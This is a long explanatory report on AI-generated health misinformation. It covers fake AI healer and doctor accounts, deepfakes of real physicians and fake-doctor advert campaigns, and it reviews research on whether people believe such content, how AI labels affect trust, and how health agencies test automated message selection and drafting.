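Operators start by inventing a person viewers might trust. Of the 250 Instagram accounts, 94 featured "holistic" experts; 82 featured people offering ancestral wisdom, such as monks and African grandmothers; 61 showed wise old people, often on farms; and 13 showed nuns, preachers or members of the Amish community. Only 25 claimed or appeared to be health professionals, so a search for fake doctors would miss most of the accounts.

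The script often comes from someone else's successful video. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes how Harry Chang, a content creator from New Zealand, promoted a Rosabella liver supplement. He copied a script from another TikTok account and added that people in Asia or Africa had long used the product. He generated two women with HeyGen and Google's Veo 3, and a voice with ElevenLabs. The video had 1.3 million views on TikTok.

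Once a character succeeds, an operator can reuse the format. Maldita.es found 23 Instagram accounts that sold the same book of natural remedies. One invented woman presented the book as her own, although the cover carried another name. Daniel Fernández-Viagas, a cybersecurity expert who advised Maldita.es (2026), thinks the operators create profiles in bulk to test which niches sell. Shared templates suggest coordination but don't prove it because, as Science Feedback points out, operators copy one another.

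Some operators also get a blue verification badge, which is supposed to show that an account belongs to a real person. Maldita.es' *Meta is giving its "verified" blue check to AI-generated "doctors" and "healers"* (2026) identified 25 Instagram accounts with the badge and an AI persona. One was Baba Matryona, a supposed Siberian healer who offered a cure for high blood pressure. Meta normally asks for photo ID but can verify some users from their activity on its platforms, which may be how these accounts qualified. Meta sells the badge as part of a subscription and promises subscribers more visibility in search.

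To lead viewers to a product, some accounts put a link in their profile, and others ask viewers to comment with a word such as "guide" to receive a link. On Instagram, 56.4% of the accounts directed users to other websites, mainly Amazon, to buy supplements, and 30.8% promoted books or documents. Factchequeado's *Doctors, quacks, and healers* (2026) found that 82% of an earlier, smaller set of 50 Spanish-language accounts tried to sell something.

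The operator doesn't need to own or stock the product. Amazon's affiliate programme gives each participant a code that forms part of their product links. When someone buys through a link, Amazon uses the code to identify the participant and pays them a commission. The operator can switch to another supplement by changing the link.

Rosabella's founder said that the brand had paid creators more than $400,000 in a month, and Chang claimed a profit of $51,000 a month in the title of one of his videos. Both men encourage others to take up this work, so they have a reason to exaggerate. Humann, a rival supplement company, has sued Ambrosia Brands over the Rosabella videos, alleging that Ambrosia coached creators to make AI adverts with fake doctors. Ambrosia responds that Humann has presented no facts showing that Ambrosia induced the creators' conduct. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that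 it did not use AI-generated accounts to promote its products.

An account can also make money without selling any remedy. Most of the TikTok accounts that Science Feedback found did not openly sell anything, but many had enough followers to qualify for the platform's Creator Rewards Program, which pays for popular videos more than a minute long. The operator can also sell the account. The person behind one verified Instagram account told Maldita.es that the account would cost at least $30,000. A buyer could then promote something else to an audience that already trusted the character.

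Some of the people who post AI health content have medical training. Indicator and the German broadcaster NDR found that a doctor had used a pseudonym to publish AI videos and sell books through Vitality Sphere, a network with millions of followers. One video shows a cartoon piece of broccoli boxing while the narrator calls it the best vegetable to fight cancer.

These investigations mostly found people who wanted money, but the investigators' methods favour that result. Sellers are easier to trace because they reuse the same characters and link to a shop. A political group that spread a vaccine rumour through ordinary-looking personal accounts would leave fewer clues, and a search for fake doctors would probably miss it.

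### Deepfakes of real doctors

A deepfake of a real doctor uses that doctor's reputation. Viewers who look up the name will find a real university or hospital page, which may convince them that the video is real too. An invented healer has no such page, but there is also no real person to discover the video and complain.

David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, learned from a colleague in August 2025 that he appeared to be on TikTok. Someone had altered footage of him at a conference so that he seemed to talk about "thermometer leg", supposedly a symptom of the menopause, and recommend a probiotic. Full Fact found that the same account had posted eight videos of Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England. The university reported the content, but TikTok found no violation. After Taylor-Robinson and his children complained, TikTok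 limited the videos' visibility. It banned the account only after Full Fact contacted the company in September, by which time the thermometer leg video had more than 365,000 views.

Many of the deepfakes linked to the website of Wellness Nest, an American supplement company that pays affiliates for sales. The company said the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it and that it had never used AI-generated content. Full Fact could not establish whether the links earned anyone a commission. It also did not check the health claims, so its investigation is evidence of false endorsements but does not show how many of the videos gave false advice.

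The Guardian reported the investigation in December 2025, and eWeek's *AI Deepfakes of Real Doctors Flood Social Media With Health Misinformation* (2025) repeats the investigation's figure of hundreds of such videos. The true number is probably higher, because investigators often hear about a deepfake from the person in it, who may not have seen it. Selbie, for example, doesn't use social media and had not seen his.

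Sellers sometimes combine an invented doctor with a real institution. Pye (2026), in *Hospital warns of AI-generated videos falsely showing doctors endorsing weight loss products*, reports that the London hospital trust Guy's and St Thomas' found videos of its supposed doctors recommending weight loss patches. The trust checked the names and found it employed none of them. The American Medical Association has asked lawmakers for stronger protection of doctors' identities, according to Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026).

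### Paid adverts

Sellers can pay for adverts instead of waiting for a video to become popular. *The doctors weren't real. The €400 million business was* (Silverman, 2026) describes an investigation by Indicator and six partners into adverts on Meta's platforms. They linked more than 70 invented doctors and health experts to the marketing of apps, supplements and devices by Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian company, and by its subsidiaries, partners and companies it had invested in. One advert, headlined "Cardiologist Warns", cited a gynaecologist and led to an article that quoted an endocrinologist and a neurologist. All three were invented, and all recommended the same diet app.

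Kilo had revenue of €404.3 million in 2025 and spent €221.5 million on marketing, according to Maldita.es' *Médicos falsos, apps de "bienestar" y un negocio millonario* (2026). The partners in the investigation analysed about 32,000 adverts, which Meta had shown more than 443 million times in the European Union between October 2024 and June 2026. Before it appeared, Kilo announced that it would withdraw five products, audit its subsidiaries' marketing and introduce rules on synthetic content.

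These figures measure the use of fake doctors better than the use of AI, because some of the portraits were ordinary stock photographs. A larger collection of 350,549 misleading Facebook health adverts from 2023 to 2026 also includes some that did not use AI. The Social Science Research Council puts their total reach in the EU at almost 878 million. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, so the total must count many people more than once. According to the Irish Times' *Facebook, Google 'profited from adverts for illegal medicines', report claims* (2026), 1,221 of the adverts urged people with type 2 diabetes to stop taking metformin.

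### Recognising AI content

Investigators also make mistakes about which videos are AI-generated. Hallam's researchers judged by eye, which becomes less reliable as video generators improve. Maldita.es used Google's Gemini to look for SynthID, an invisible watermark in content from Google's AI tools. Finding the watermark is strong evidence that a video is AI-generated, but a video without it may still have been made with another company's AI program. Maldita.es also relied on labels, which are most common among operators who follow the rules, and on visible flaws, which are most common among those who work carelessly.

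Science Feedback used Hive, a program that estimates how likely a video is to contain AI-generated material. Even a program that is usually right can distort a count. Suppose 100 of 1,000 health videos are AI-generated, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the human-made ones. It would flag 135 videos, of which 90 are AI-generated and 45 are human-made. The researcher would report a share of 13.5% when the true figure is 10%, and a third of the flagged videos would be human-made.

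### Missing platform data

Even with better detection, researchers would need a random sample of health posts, weighted by views, to reliably estimate what share of the health content people see is AI-generated and false. Only the platforms have the records to draw that sample. Outsiders can count the bad accounts they find, but they don't know how many health posts there are or how often people saw them.

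Platform data has also become harder to get. Journalists could search public Facebook and Instagram posts with CrowdTangle until August 2024, when Meta, which owned the tool, closed it. Meta offered a replacement mainly to academic and non-profit researchers, who have to apply. X, formerly Twitter, ended free access to most of its data in 2023. Hallam collected its TikTok results with Zeeschuimer, a browser tool that records the posts a website displays, so Hallam could study only the posts TikTok showed its account.

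Adverts in the EU are an exception, because EU law requires large platforms to publish how many people each advert reached. The investigators used these figures to calculate the reach of the Kilo adverts. Meta doesn't publish comparable figures for the United States or Canada. Former Kilo employees told Silverman that the United States was the company's main market, so the 443 million European showings may be the smaller part of the total.

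### What doctors report

In a 2026 survey by the Physicians Foundation, 31% of American physicians said that misinformation influenced their patients a great deal, up from 24% a year earlier. Social media was named as the biggest driver by 48%, and AI chatbots by only 3%. TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026) concludes that AI is not behind the increase.

The survey is good evidence that doctors worry more about social media than about chatbots, although a third of them said that AI frequently contributes to misinformation. It provides little information about AI-generated posts, because a physician who blamed social media might have been thinking of a human influencer, an AI video or both. Indicator describes a woman whose relative believed a claim by "Dr. Valentine" that soaking the feet in hydrogen peroxide resets the immune system. Dr. Valentine is an AI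 character in surgical scrubs with more than 1.3 million followers. If the relative repeated the claim to a physician, the physician would probably blame social media and might never learn that the doctor in the video was AI-generated.

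## Do people believe it, and does it change what they do?

Someone who believes "Dr. Valentine" about hydrogen peroxide foot soaks may never try one, or may try one and come to no harm. A false post makes a person ill only if they see it, believe it, decide to act on it and then do so, and the action is dangerous. People drop out at every step. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* treats credibility, behaviour and clinical harm as separate outcomes because evidence of one doesn't establish the next.

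Researchers have studied whether people believe misinformation far more than whether it changes what they do, and few studies have measured behaviour directly. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) concluded that misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs, modest effects on attitudes and small effects on intentions. Most of this research concerns misinformation in general, and there is less evidence on AI-generated content at every step from belief to behaviour.

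| Step | Evidence on misinformation in general | Evidence on AI-generated misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Believing a claim | Strong, from many experiments | Moderate, from a small number of experiments |
| Intending to act on it | Moderate; average effects are small and some experiments find none | Very little |
| Acting on it | Limited, mostly from population studies | Individual cases |
| Becoming ill | Limited, from population studies and models | Individual cases |

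### Judging what is true

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) ran an early test of whether people believe AI-written falsehoods, reported in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*. They collected true and false tweets from Twitter users and had GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, write others on the same 11 topics, which included vaccine safety, antibiotics and homeopathy for cancer. The 697 participants judged whether the tweets they saw were true and whether a person or an AI had written them.

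In one experiment, participants accepted 11% of GPT-3's false tweets as true, compared with 8% of false tweets by people. The gap is statistically significant, but Spitale and colleagues describe it as small. It was larger for accurate tweets, where participants accepted 84% of GPT-3's and 72% of those by people. Participants also judged GPT-3's tweets about six seconds faster, which suggests the tweets were easier to read.

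Participants could not tell tweets written by people from tweets written by GPT-3, and attributed 63% of each to a person. After the quiz, they rated their ability to recognise AI text at 1.7 out of 5, down from about 2.7. Their confidence in recognising disinformation rose from 3.05 to 3.49, although they had not yet seen their scores.

People probably do worse in an ordinary feed, where nobody asks them to look for falsehoods. The topics also included climate change and the flat Earth, and many of the health claims were familiar myths, so the results may not hold for a plausible new claim about a drug. Newer models write better than GPT-3, so the three-point gap could be wider today, but this experiment can't show that.

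A later systematic review in *BMC Public Health* supports the finding about authorship. Saeidnia, Jahani and colleagues (2026) examined 15 studies published between January 2023 and August 2025 and concluded that people often struggle to distinguish AI-generated health misinformation from misinformation written by people. They also found that people's willingness to share a post was not closely tied to how accurate they thought it was. This fits earlier research that van der Linden and colleagues describe, in which people shared claims they knew to be false because they found them entertaining or expected social rewards. Someone who doesn't believe a claim about a false cure can therefore still pass it on to someone who does.

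### The apparent source

*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) compared trust in health information from a language model and from health professionals. On average, participants rated their trust in the model's text at 3.97 out of 5 and in the professionals' text at 3.89. These ratings don't show that participants believed anything false, but they suggest that readers would not spot an error in a model's text from the way it is written.

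In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) gave 405 people four short texts in Polish, two true and two false. One false text promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of patients with high blood pressure don't need medication. Each participant saw all four texts in a single format and rated their credibility from 1 to 5.

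| Format | Average rating of true texts | Average rating of false texts |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| Conversation with ChatGPT | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Discussion forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 |

The format did not significantly affect ratings of true texts, but participants found false texts more credible in a ChatGPT conversation than in an article, and most credible in a forum post. The conversational format may therefore affect credibility more than the apparent AI source does. The forum posts also carried a username that suggested health expertise, which may partly explain their higher credibility. If so, an operator's AI-written text would be more convincing when presented as advice from a knowledgeable person than as an answer from a chatbot.

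Even on the forum, participants rated the false texts below the midpoint of the scale on average. Those who often used language models were neither more nor less likely to believe the ChatGPT version. The exact differences may not hold elsewhere, because the study used only two false texts and its sample was 80% women and largely recruited through a university.

Video may be more convincing than text. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of deepfake research, describes two experiments in which participants rated misinformation as more vivid and credible when they saw it as a deepfake than when they read it. This matters for health because many of the accounts investigators have found show an apparent doctor or healer speaking to the camera.

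### What a label does

A label on AI-generated posts identifies their origin, but such posts can be accurate as well as false. To reduce the harm from misinformation without weakening good health advice, the label would have to lower trust in false posts more than in true ones.

Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, tested AI labels on health-related posts with 800 people in China. Each participant read an accurate and a false news item, and an accurate and a false advert. For half of them, every post carried a yellow warning sign and the words "Content generated by AI". The label had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people found the posts. On a seven-point scale, the false news item scored 4.64 for accuracy with and without the label.

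The label may even have made participants slightly more willing to share the false posts. Li and Yang recruited the whole labelled group before recruiting the unlabelled one, so the groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would have prevented. More than nine in ten participants had a university degree, and people with less education might respond differently.

Other experiments have found that AI labels reduce trust in messages even when nothing is wrong with them. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, text by health professionals scored 4.01 for trust when labelled as human-written and 3.76 when wrongly labelled as AI-generated. Across all the texts, the label affected trust more than the actual source did.

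*The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, is the most detailed test of how people respond when a health agency discloses its use of AI. In December 2024, the researchers showed 1,500 American adults four real social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. The posts covered antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, the posts were made without AI, so any effect came from what participants read about AI and not from the quality of the posts.

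The researchers divided participants into five groups:

- One group saw no mention of AI.
- One saw a statement that the CDC had not used AI.
- One saw "This message was edited by AI".
- One saw "This message was generated by AI".
- One saw no mention of AI until the end, when they read that news reports had found the CDC using it without telling the public.

Disclosing the use of AI at the start lowered the posts' credibility, which was high to begin with, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Saying that AI had edited the posts did no better than saying it had generated them. The groups clicked on links to further information at similar rates. Stating that the CDC had not used AI was no more effective than not mentioning AI, which suggests that participants didn't suspect AI until someone mentioned it.

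Participants who saw the disclosure at the start also learned less. Long and colleagues report a 17% loss, but this appears to be a reduction in the odds of a correct answer (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones). Participants answered about 79% of the questions correctly on average, so 17% lower odds would mean a drop of only about three percentage points.

Late disclosure reduced the CDC's trustworthiness by half a point more than early disclosure did. The researchers conclude that early disclosure left trust in the CDC intact, although they also report that disclosure lowered it by an average of 0.18 points. That average seems to combine the early and late groups, in which case the late group could account for nearly all of the drop.

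An agency that uses AI will therefore lose a little trust if it says so, and risks losing more if it keeps quiet and a journalist finds out. A fuller explanation might reduce the loss from disclosure. Long and colleagues cite research by Altay and Gilardi (2024), who found that most people took an AI label to mean the content was fully automated. The loss of trust disappeared when readers learned that AI had played only a limited part. But a social media post has little room for such an explanation.

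Of these three experiments, only Li and Yang's tested false posts, and the label did not help readers tell them from accurate ones. Saeidnia and colleagues found that labels can make AI-generated misinformation seem less accurate in some contexts, so the evidence is mixed. Li and Yang also describe an "implied truth" effect, in which people find false posts more credible because they carry no warning. If agencies label their posts and sellers don't, even where the law requires it, viewers might trust the sellers more.

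General suspicion is a poor substitute for telling true from false. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero cite a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants in which people rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. A reader who distrusts every health post will ignore the beetroot capsules, but may also ignore a correct vaccine reminder.

### When people know a video is fake

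A label identifying a specific video as a deepfake gives viewers a better reason to disregard it, but the video can still influence them. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments testing this, with 673 participants in total. In the second, participants watched a deepfake of an invented local official admitting to taking a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

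Participants who received no warning gave an average guilt rating of 2.14, compared with 0.62 among those who had read beforehand that the video was a deepfake. A comparison group, who watched a version in which background noise hid the confession, averaged −0.29. The warning therefore reduced the video's effect on the ratings by about three-fifths. A general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the guilt rating by a similar amount, but did little to convince people that this video was fake.

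Some participants relied on the confession even though they believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that these participants may have treated the video as a clue in a made-up story. The experiments also were not about health, but they give some reason to doubt that a label on the deepfake of David Taylor-Robinson would have made every viewer disregard its claim about "thermometer leg".

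### From belief to intention

The strongest evidence that health misinformation changes intentions comes from research on vaccines. In September 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was publicly available, Loomba and colleagues (2021) surveyed 8,000 people in the UK and the United States. According to Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*, 54.1% of British participants and 42.5% of Americans first said they would "definitely" accept a vaccine. After participants saw misinformation from social media, those shares fell by 6.2 and 6.4 percentage points.

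The researchers measured these declines against a comparison group that had seen factual posts, so merely reading about vaccines can't explain them. Misinformation that sounded scientific was associated with larger declines. This raises concern about language models because they can give any claim a scientific tone, but the study did not test AI-generated posts.

Loomba and colleagues showed participants five posts and asked about their intentions straight afterwards. People on social media see such posts among many others, may scroll past them, and have time to hear from a doctor or friend before deciding. Heidi Larson, one of the researchers, told the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine that the study could not replicate a real social media platform.

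By contrast, *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which reading one piece of true or false information about vaccination did not significantly change participants' willingness to have a COVID-19 vaccine.

Repetition may help explain the difference. Van der Linden and colleagues report that people find a claim more believable each time they encounter it, even if it contradicts what they already know, and that the increases are largest in the first few exposures. One post may therefore have little effect even if five have more, and a single-post experiment may underestimate the effect of a campaign that repeats a claim from several accounts.

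A post can also change intentions without containing anything false. In early 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that officials were investigating. There was no evidence that the vaccine had caused the death, but the headline suggested that it had. The story became the most shared on Facebook in the first quarter of the year. Van der Linden and colleagues cite estimates that it harmed attitudes to vaccination much more than the misinformation that fact-checkers had flagged. Experiments in which people sort true claims from false ones don't measure this kind of harm.

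### Vaccination and disease

Researchers usually test whether misinformation changes what people do by comparing places or periods with more and less of it. In one study of 166 countries from 2000 to 2018, described by van der Linden and colleagues, a one-point rise on a five-point scale of foreign disinformation on social media was associated with a two-percentage-point drop in the average vaccination rate. Countries that attract such campaigns may also have wars or weak health services, so disinformation may not account for the whole drop.

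Research from Italy comes closer to isolating a cause. It used changes in media coverage of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and found that the coverage reduced childhood immunisation. But it studied news coverage of a well-known scare, which is very different from an AI healer's Instagram account.

Behaviour can also influence belief. In one meta-analysis, people's behaviour during the pandemic predicted whether they later believed COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Someone who has decided against a vaccine may then look for a reason and find one in a false post.

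DeVerna and colleagues cite three papers as evidence that antivaccine content reduced vaccination and contributed to disease. One, by Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2026), examines the effects of antivaccine tweets on COVID-19 vaccinations, cases and deaths. Filippo Menczer also coauthored the article by DeVerna and colleagues. Another paper models how misinformation could amplify an epidemic, so its results depend on its assumptions about how people respond.

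None of these vaccine studies isolates AI-generated content. The data from the 166 countries and Loomba and colleagues' survey both predate ChatGPT. AI-generated posts could have a larger effect if they reach more people or suit their readers better. They could also add little if they mostly replace equally misleading human-made posts.

Direct experiments are unlikely to settle whether health misinformation changes what people do, because an effect too rare for them to detect can still harm many people. Felipe's cinnamon and vinegar video had 3.1 million views. If that many people watched a similar video and one in 10,000 stopped taking a diabetes drug, 310 people would stop. An experiment with 1,500 participants would probably not include even one such person, and researchers could not ethically let a participant stop the treatment anyway.

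### A case of bromide poisoning

Individual cases can link AI advice to illness more directly. DeVerna and colleagues recount a case that Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk published in 2025. A 60-year-old man had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He then replaced the salt with sodium bromide, which is poisonous in large amounts, and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations.

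His doctors did not learn that he had used ChatGPT until days into treatment, when he was lucid enough to tell them. They could not retrieve the conversation, so they could not know exactly what it contained. ChatGPT may have recommended bromide as a food, or the man may have misunderstood a mention of bromide as a substitute for chloride in some other use, and these failures would need different remedies.

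The case is good evidence that a person can come to serious harm after consulting a chatbot, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also began with a private question, not a social media post. A harmful post may stay online where a regulator can see it, but a doctor might never connect it to a patient. DeVerna and colleagues point out that drug side effects generate official reports, which accumulate until a pattern becomes visible. AI advice has no equivalent, so a lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that it does no harm.

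### Persuading people to vaccinate

Health agencies could use the same persuasive ability to help people. Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of personalised AI conversations with parents about the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical and other cancers. The trial measured whether parents intended to have their children vaccinated. DeVerna and colleagues cite its preliminary findings as evidence that language models can influence attitudes on medical subjects.

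Unlike a leaflet, a conversation can respond to a parent's particular worry. One parent may fear side effects, while another thinks a 12-year-old is too young for a vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus. A general message would have to cover both concerns briefly or leave one out.

Research suggests that conversations with AI can either weaken or strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which such conversations durably reduced belief. In 2026, Costello and other colleagues reported that language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories. A health agency and an opponent of vaccination could therefore use similar software to try to persuade the same parents.

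Evidence from trials of conversations with AI doesn't apply directly to social media posts, because trial participants have agreed to talk to the AI, while most people look at a post for a few seconds and can't question it. Trials that measure only parents' intentions also can't establish how many more children would get the vaccine, since a parent who intends to vaccinate a child still has to book an appointment and turn up.

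## How do health agencies use automated messages, and how accurate are they?

Health agencies can use software to pick out posts that other people have written, to draft new posts for staff to edit, or to answer the public's questions directly. How much an agency can check beforehand depends on which use it chooses.

Health agency staff can check automated messages before release, as far as their time allows. When software selects existing posts, staff can read each one in full, open its links and see who wrote it. When a language model drafts a message, staff can check every claim, but they have no human author to ask about a surprising figure, which the model may have made up.

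A chatbot writes its answer only after someone asks a question, so agency staff can't review the answer before that person sees it. The agency can check the documents the chatbot draws on, test it on sample questions, and add software that blocks certain answers. Even with these precautions, a chatbot that answers 1,000 test questions without a mistake could be wrong on about 0.3% of similar questions. If the public asks it 100,000 questions a month, it could give up to 300 wrong answers.

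### Selecting posts about HIV

*Living health-promotion campaigns for communities in the United States* (Chan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest field test of software that selects posts. The researchers wanted to give local agencies a steady supply of posts encouraging HIV testing and prevention among men who have sex with men, without the cost of designing a new campaign.

The researchers collected 13,314 tweets about HIV through keyword searches and from experts' accounts. Research assistants marked a tweet as "actionable" if it told people what to do, gave them information they could act on, or described what other people do about HIV. For example, they counted "This is how you use a condom", with a link to a video, but not "Condoms are safe". Only 607 tweets qualified.

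The researchers used the marked tweets to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. In a validation test, it found 90% of the actionable tweets, and 69% of the tweets it flagged were actionable. Of the 50 tweets it ranked highest, 48 were actionable.

The assistants answered three questions, none of which was about whether a tweet was true. They marked as actionable a tweet stating that 50% of teenagers weren't using condoms, and they could do this without checking the figure. A classifier trained on such decisions can learn to recognize advice, but it doesn't learn to tell whether the advice is good.

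During the field trial, the system collected more than 180,000 tweets a day. Filters kept tweets on topics such as condoms and testing, and removed those about women, other countries or particular places in the United States. The system then ranked the remaining tweets by how actionable they were, used the number of likes to break ties, and sent the top 200 to a researcher to vet.

Chan and colleagues describe the vetting in two ways. In one passage, they say a researcher compared the top 200 posts with CDC recommendations. The researcher would keep a post recommending condoms together with PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection, but reject one that called abstinence the most effective prevention. In describing their two experiments, however, they say vetting removed posts with explicit content, profanity or details of a specific event.

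Only a comparison with CDC advice could be expected to catch medical errors. Even then, the abstinence example is more a question of which approach to recommend than a false claim, because people who abstain from sex do avoid catching HIV through sex.

### Perceived and factual accuracy

Chan and colleagues next tested the posts on their intended audience. In September and October 2023, 260 gay and bisexual men in the United States each read 36 posts in random order. A researcher had vetted 12 of them. The classifier had ranked another 12 highly, but no one had vetted them, and the last 12 were randomly selected tweets containing HIV keywords. The men rated each post on six measures, including how clearly it told them what to do and whether they would share it.

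For "perceived accuracy", one of the six measures, the men rated a single statement, "I believe this message is truthful", from 1 to 7. The average was 5.25, slightly above "somewhat agree". This measure shows whether readers believed a post and did not involve comparing the post with medical evidence.

Readers can believe a message about HIV that is wrong. For example, a post might tell men to take a home test a week after unprotected sex. Many readers would probably rate it as truthful because it is clear and sounds responsible, and it would also score well on actionability because it tells people exactly what to do. But home tests can miss an infection for up to three months after exposure, so a man who tests negative after a week may wrongly conclude that he is safe.

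Readers can also doubt true claims. Someone whose treatment keeps HIV at undetectable levels can't pass it on through sex, but a reader who has never heard this might rate a post saying so as false. An agency that selected posts by perceived accuracy could therefore reject correct information that its audience most needs to learn.

The men rated the classifier's posts, whether or not a researcher had vetted them, as more truthful than the randomly selected tweets. The random tweets were a weak comparison, because a tweet needed only an HIV keyword to be included.

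It is less clear whether vetting made the posts seem more accurate. In their results, Chan and colleagues list five measures on which vetted posts did better than unvetted ones, and perceived accuracy is not among them. In their discussion, however, they write that the men rated the vetted posts as more accurate. Because of this conflict, the experiment is weak evidence that vetting improves perceived accuracy. It provides no evidence on factual accuracy, which a search for profanity and event details would not be expected to improve.

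### What the agencies shared

Chan and colleagues approached about 100 public health agencies and community organisations for their field trial. The 19 that took part served 42 counties. Between February 2022 and June 2023, each received about 30 recommended posts a day, six days a week, for eight weeks. Staff chose which posts to share and added their own comments, pictures or links.

The researchers recommended 10,151 different posts. The 5,154 experimental posts had passed through the classifier and human vetting, while 4,997 controls were picked at random from the remaining tweets. The agencies did not know which were which. They shared experimental posts 273 times and control posts 39 times, a ratio of seven to one.

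This is good evidence that the method finds posts that agencies are willing to share. But the experimental posts differed from the controls in both ranking and vetting, so the trial can't separate the classifier's effect from that of the person who checked its choices. Some control posts may also have been obviously unsuitable for a health department.

The trial's controls were other people's tweets, and it did not compare the system with posts that agencies had written themselves. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, an interview with one of the researchers, describes the controls as "traditional posts", which could be misread as meaning that the system outperformed ordinary health campaigns.

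The agencies used few of the recommendations. The researchers asked each agency to share five to ten a week, but the agencies shared only 312 posts, or about two a week each. Two agencies dropped out because of staffing problems, and two never shared anything.

The public's response was also modest, with the experimental posts attracting 241 likes, shares, replies and quotes, or about 0.9 per post, compared with 1.4 for the controls. The difference was not statistically significant. Dolores Albarracín, who led the research, told Penn LDI that the studies did not test whether people who saw the posts changed their behaviour, and that a trial with Philadelphia residents would be the next step.

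Chan and colleagues measured what agencies shared and how people responded, so the trial gives no error rate for the posts. To find one, a reviewer would have to check the agencies' own comments as well as the original tweets, because both could contain mistakes. One reviewer spending two minutes on each post could compare all 312 with CDC guidance in just over ten hours.

The classifier could also become outdated. The researchers developed it with tweets from 2010 to 2018 and did not include a way for it to learn from newer ones. Those tweets predate the first long-acting injection to prevent HIV, which the United States approved in December 2021. The classifier might therefore rank useful posts about the injection too low or continue to favour older advice. Chan and colleagues recommend reviewing the model when new prevention methods appear.

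The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Used for Real-Time Selection of Actionable Messages* reports the researchers' warning that agencies using the method must have people vet messages to avoid harmful content and misinformation. This is sensible, since the classifier doesn't check facts. But the study did not measure how much misinformation the vetting removed, so an agency can't use it to decide how thorough its own vetting needs to be.

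### Drafting messages for staff

Research on AI-drafted health messages has mostly tested whether the drafts persuade people. In *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025) had ChatGPT 3.5 write messages, some sombre and some humorous, about five lesser-known effects of smoking, including blindness and hip fractures. Most of the 480 American smokers in the experiment read one of these messages, while a comparison group read about how tobacco grows.

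The smokers who read about the health effects rated their own risk of those effects higher than the comparison group did, but their intentions to quit were not significantly stronger. They found the source more credible when the researchers attributed the message to human experts rather than to AI. The attribution made no difference to the other outcomes.

Chang and colleagues reviewed every message for incorrect content before the experiment. The review protected participants, but it also means the results describe checked messages, not ChatGPT's unaided output. Their account of the review doesn't include the number of errors they found.

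That number would have been useful because the task gave ChatGPT plenty of room to add claims. ChatGPT wrote 500-word messages from facts in an American Lung Association blog post that covered each effect in one or two sentences. Some of the extra words would have set the tone, but others may have added details that were not in the post.

Lim and Schmälzle used Bloom, an openly available language model, to write short social media messages that encouraged people to take folic acid or discouraged them from vaping. Chang and colleagues describe this earlier work as promising evidence that AI can produce messages with a particular purpose and style. Such messages can still contain factual errors. For example, a folic acid post could be clear and persuasive but give the usual daily dose as 400 milligrams instead of 400 micrograms, which is a thousand times too much.

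Research on automated health messages has mostly focused on persuasion, but Karinshak and colleagues had GPT-3 write messages in favour of COVID-19 vaccination and also assessed their accuracy, relevance, completeness and need for editing. According to Chang and colleagues, the messages did not consistently meet these criteria. Yet participants who did not know the source rated GPT-3's messages as more persuasive than real ones from the CDC. Persuasiveness was therefore not a reliable sign that a draft was ready to publish.

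In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, Xia, Song and Zhu (2025) compared HPV vaccine messages written by GPT-4 with ones written by people. They based the messages on 17 factors that influence vaccination decisions, such as side effects and convenience. Sixty students in China rated how persuasive each message was, but the researchers did not score factual errors.

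GPT-4's messages were significantly more persuasive on four of the factors, and the human ones were more persuasive on convenience. The convenience result is the weakest of the five, and about one of the 17 comparisons would be expected to reach that level of significance by chance.

Some of the instructions could have led GPT-4 to write false claims. For the factor "conformity", on which GPT-4 beat the human writers, a message was supposed to present vaccination as something most people choose. But Xia and colleagues describe low HPV vaccination rates as a continuing problem, so a message that follows this instruction may persuade people with a claim that is untrue for them. Another factor called for specific numbers, but the prompt supplied no data.

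Researchers in Kenya and Nigeria compared 120 messages about vaccine hesitancy and maternal health, 40 generated by AI and 80 from traditional sources such as health ministries. One AI-generated post addressed young Kenyans' fears about fertility with the slogan "YOUNG, LIT, AND VAXXED!" In *Vaccines and motherhood*, a summary on the website of the public health network EMPHNET, the researchers call the AI messages more creative "but error-prone" and the traditional ones authoritative but rigid.

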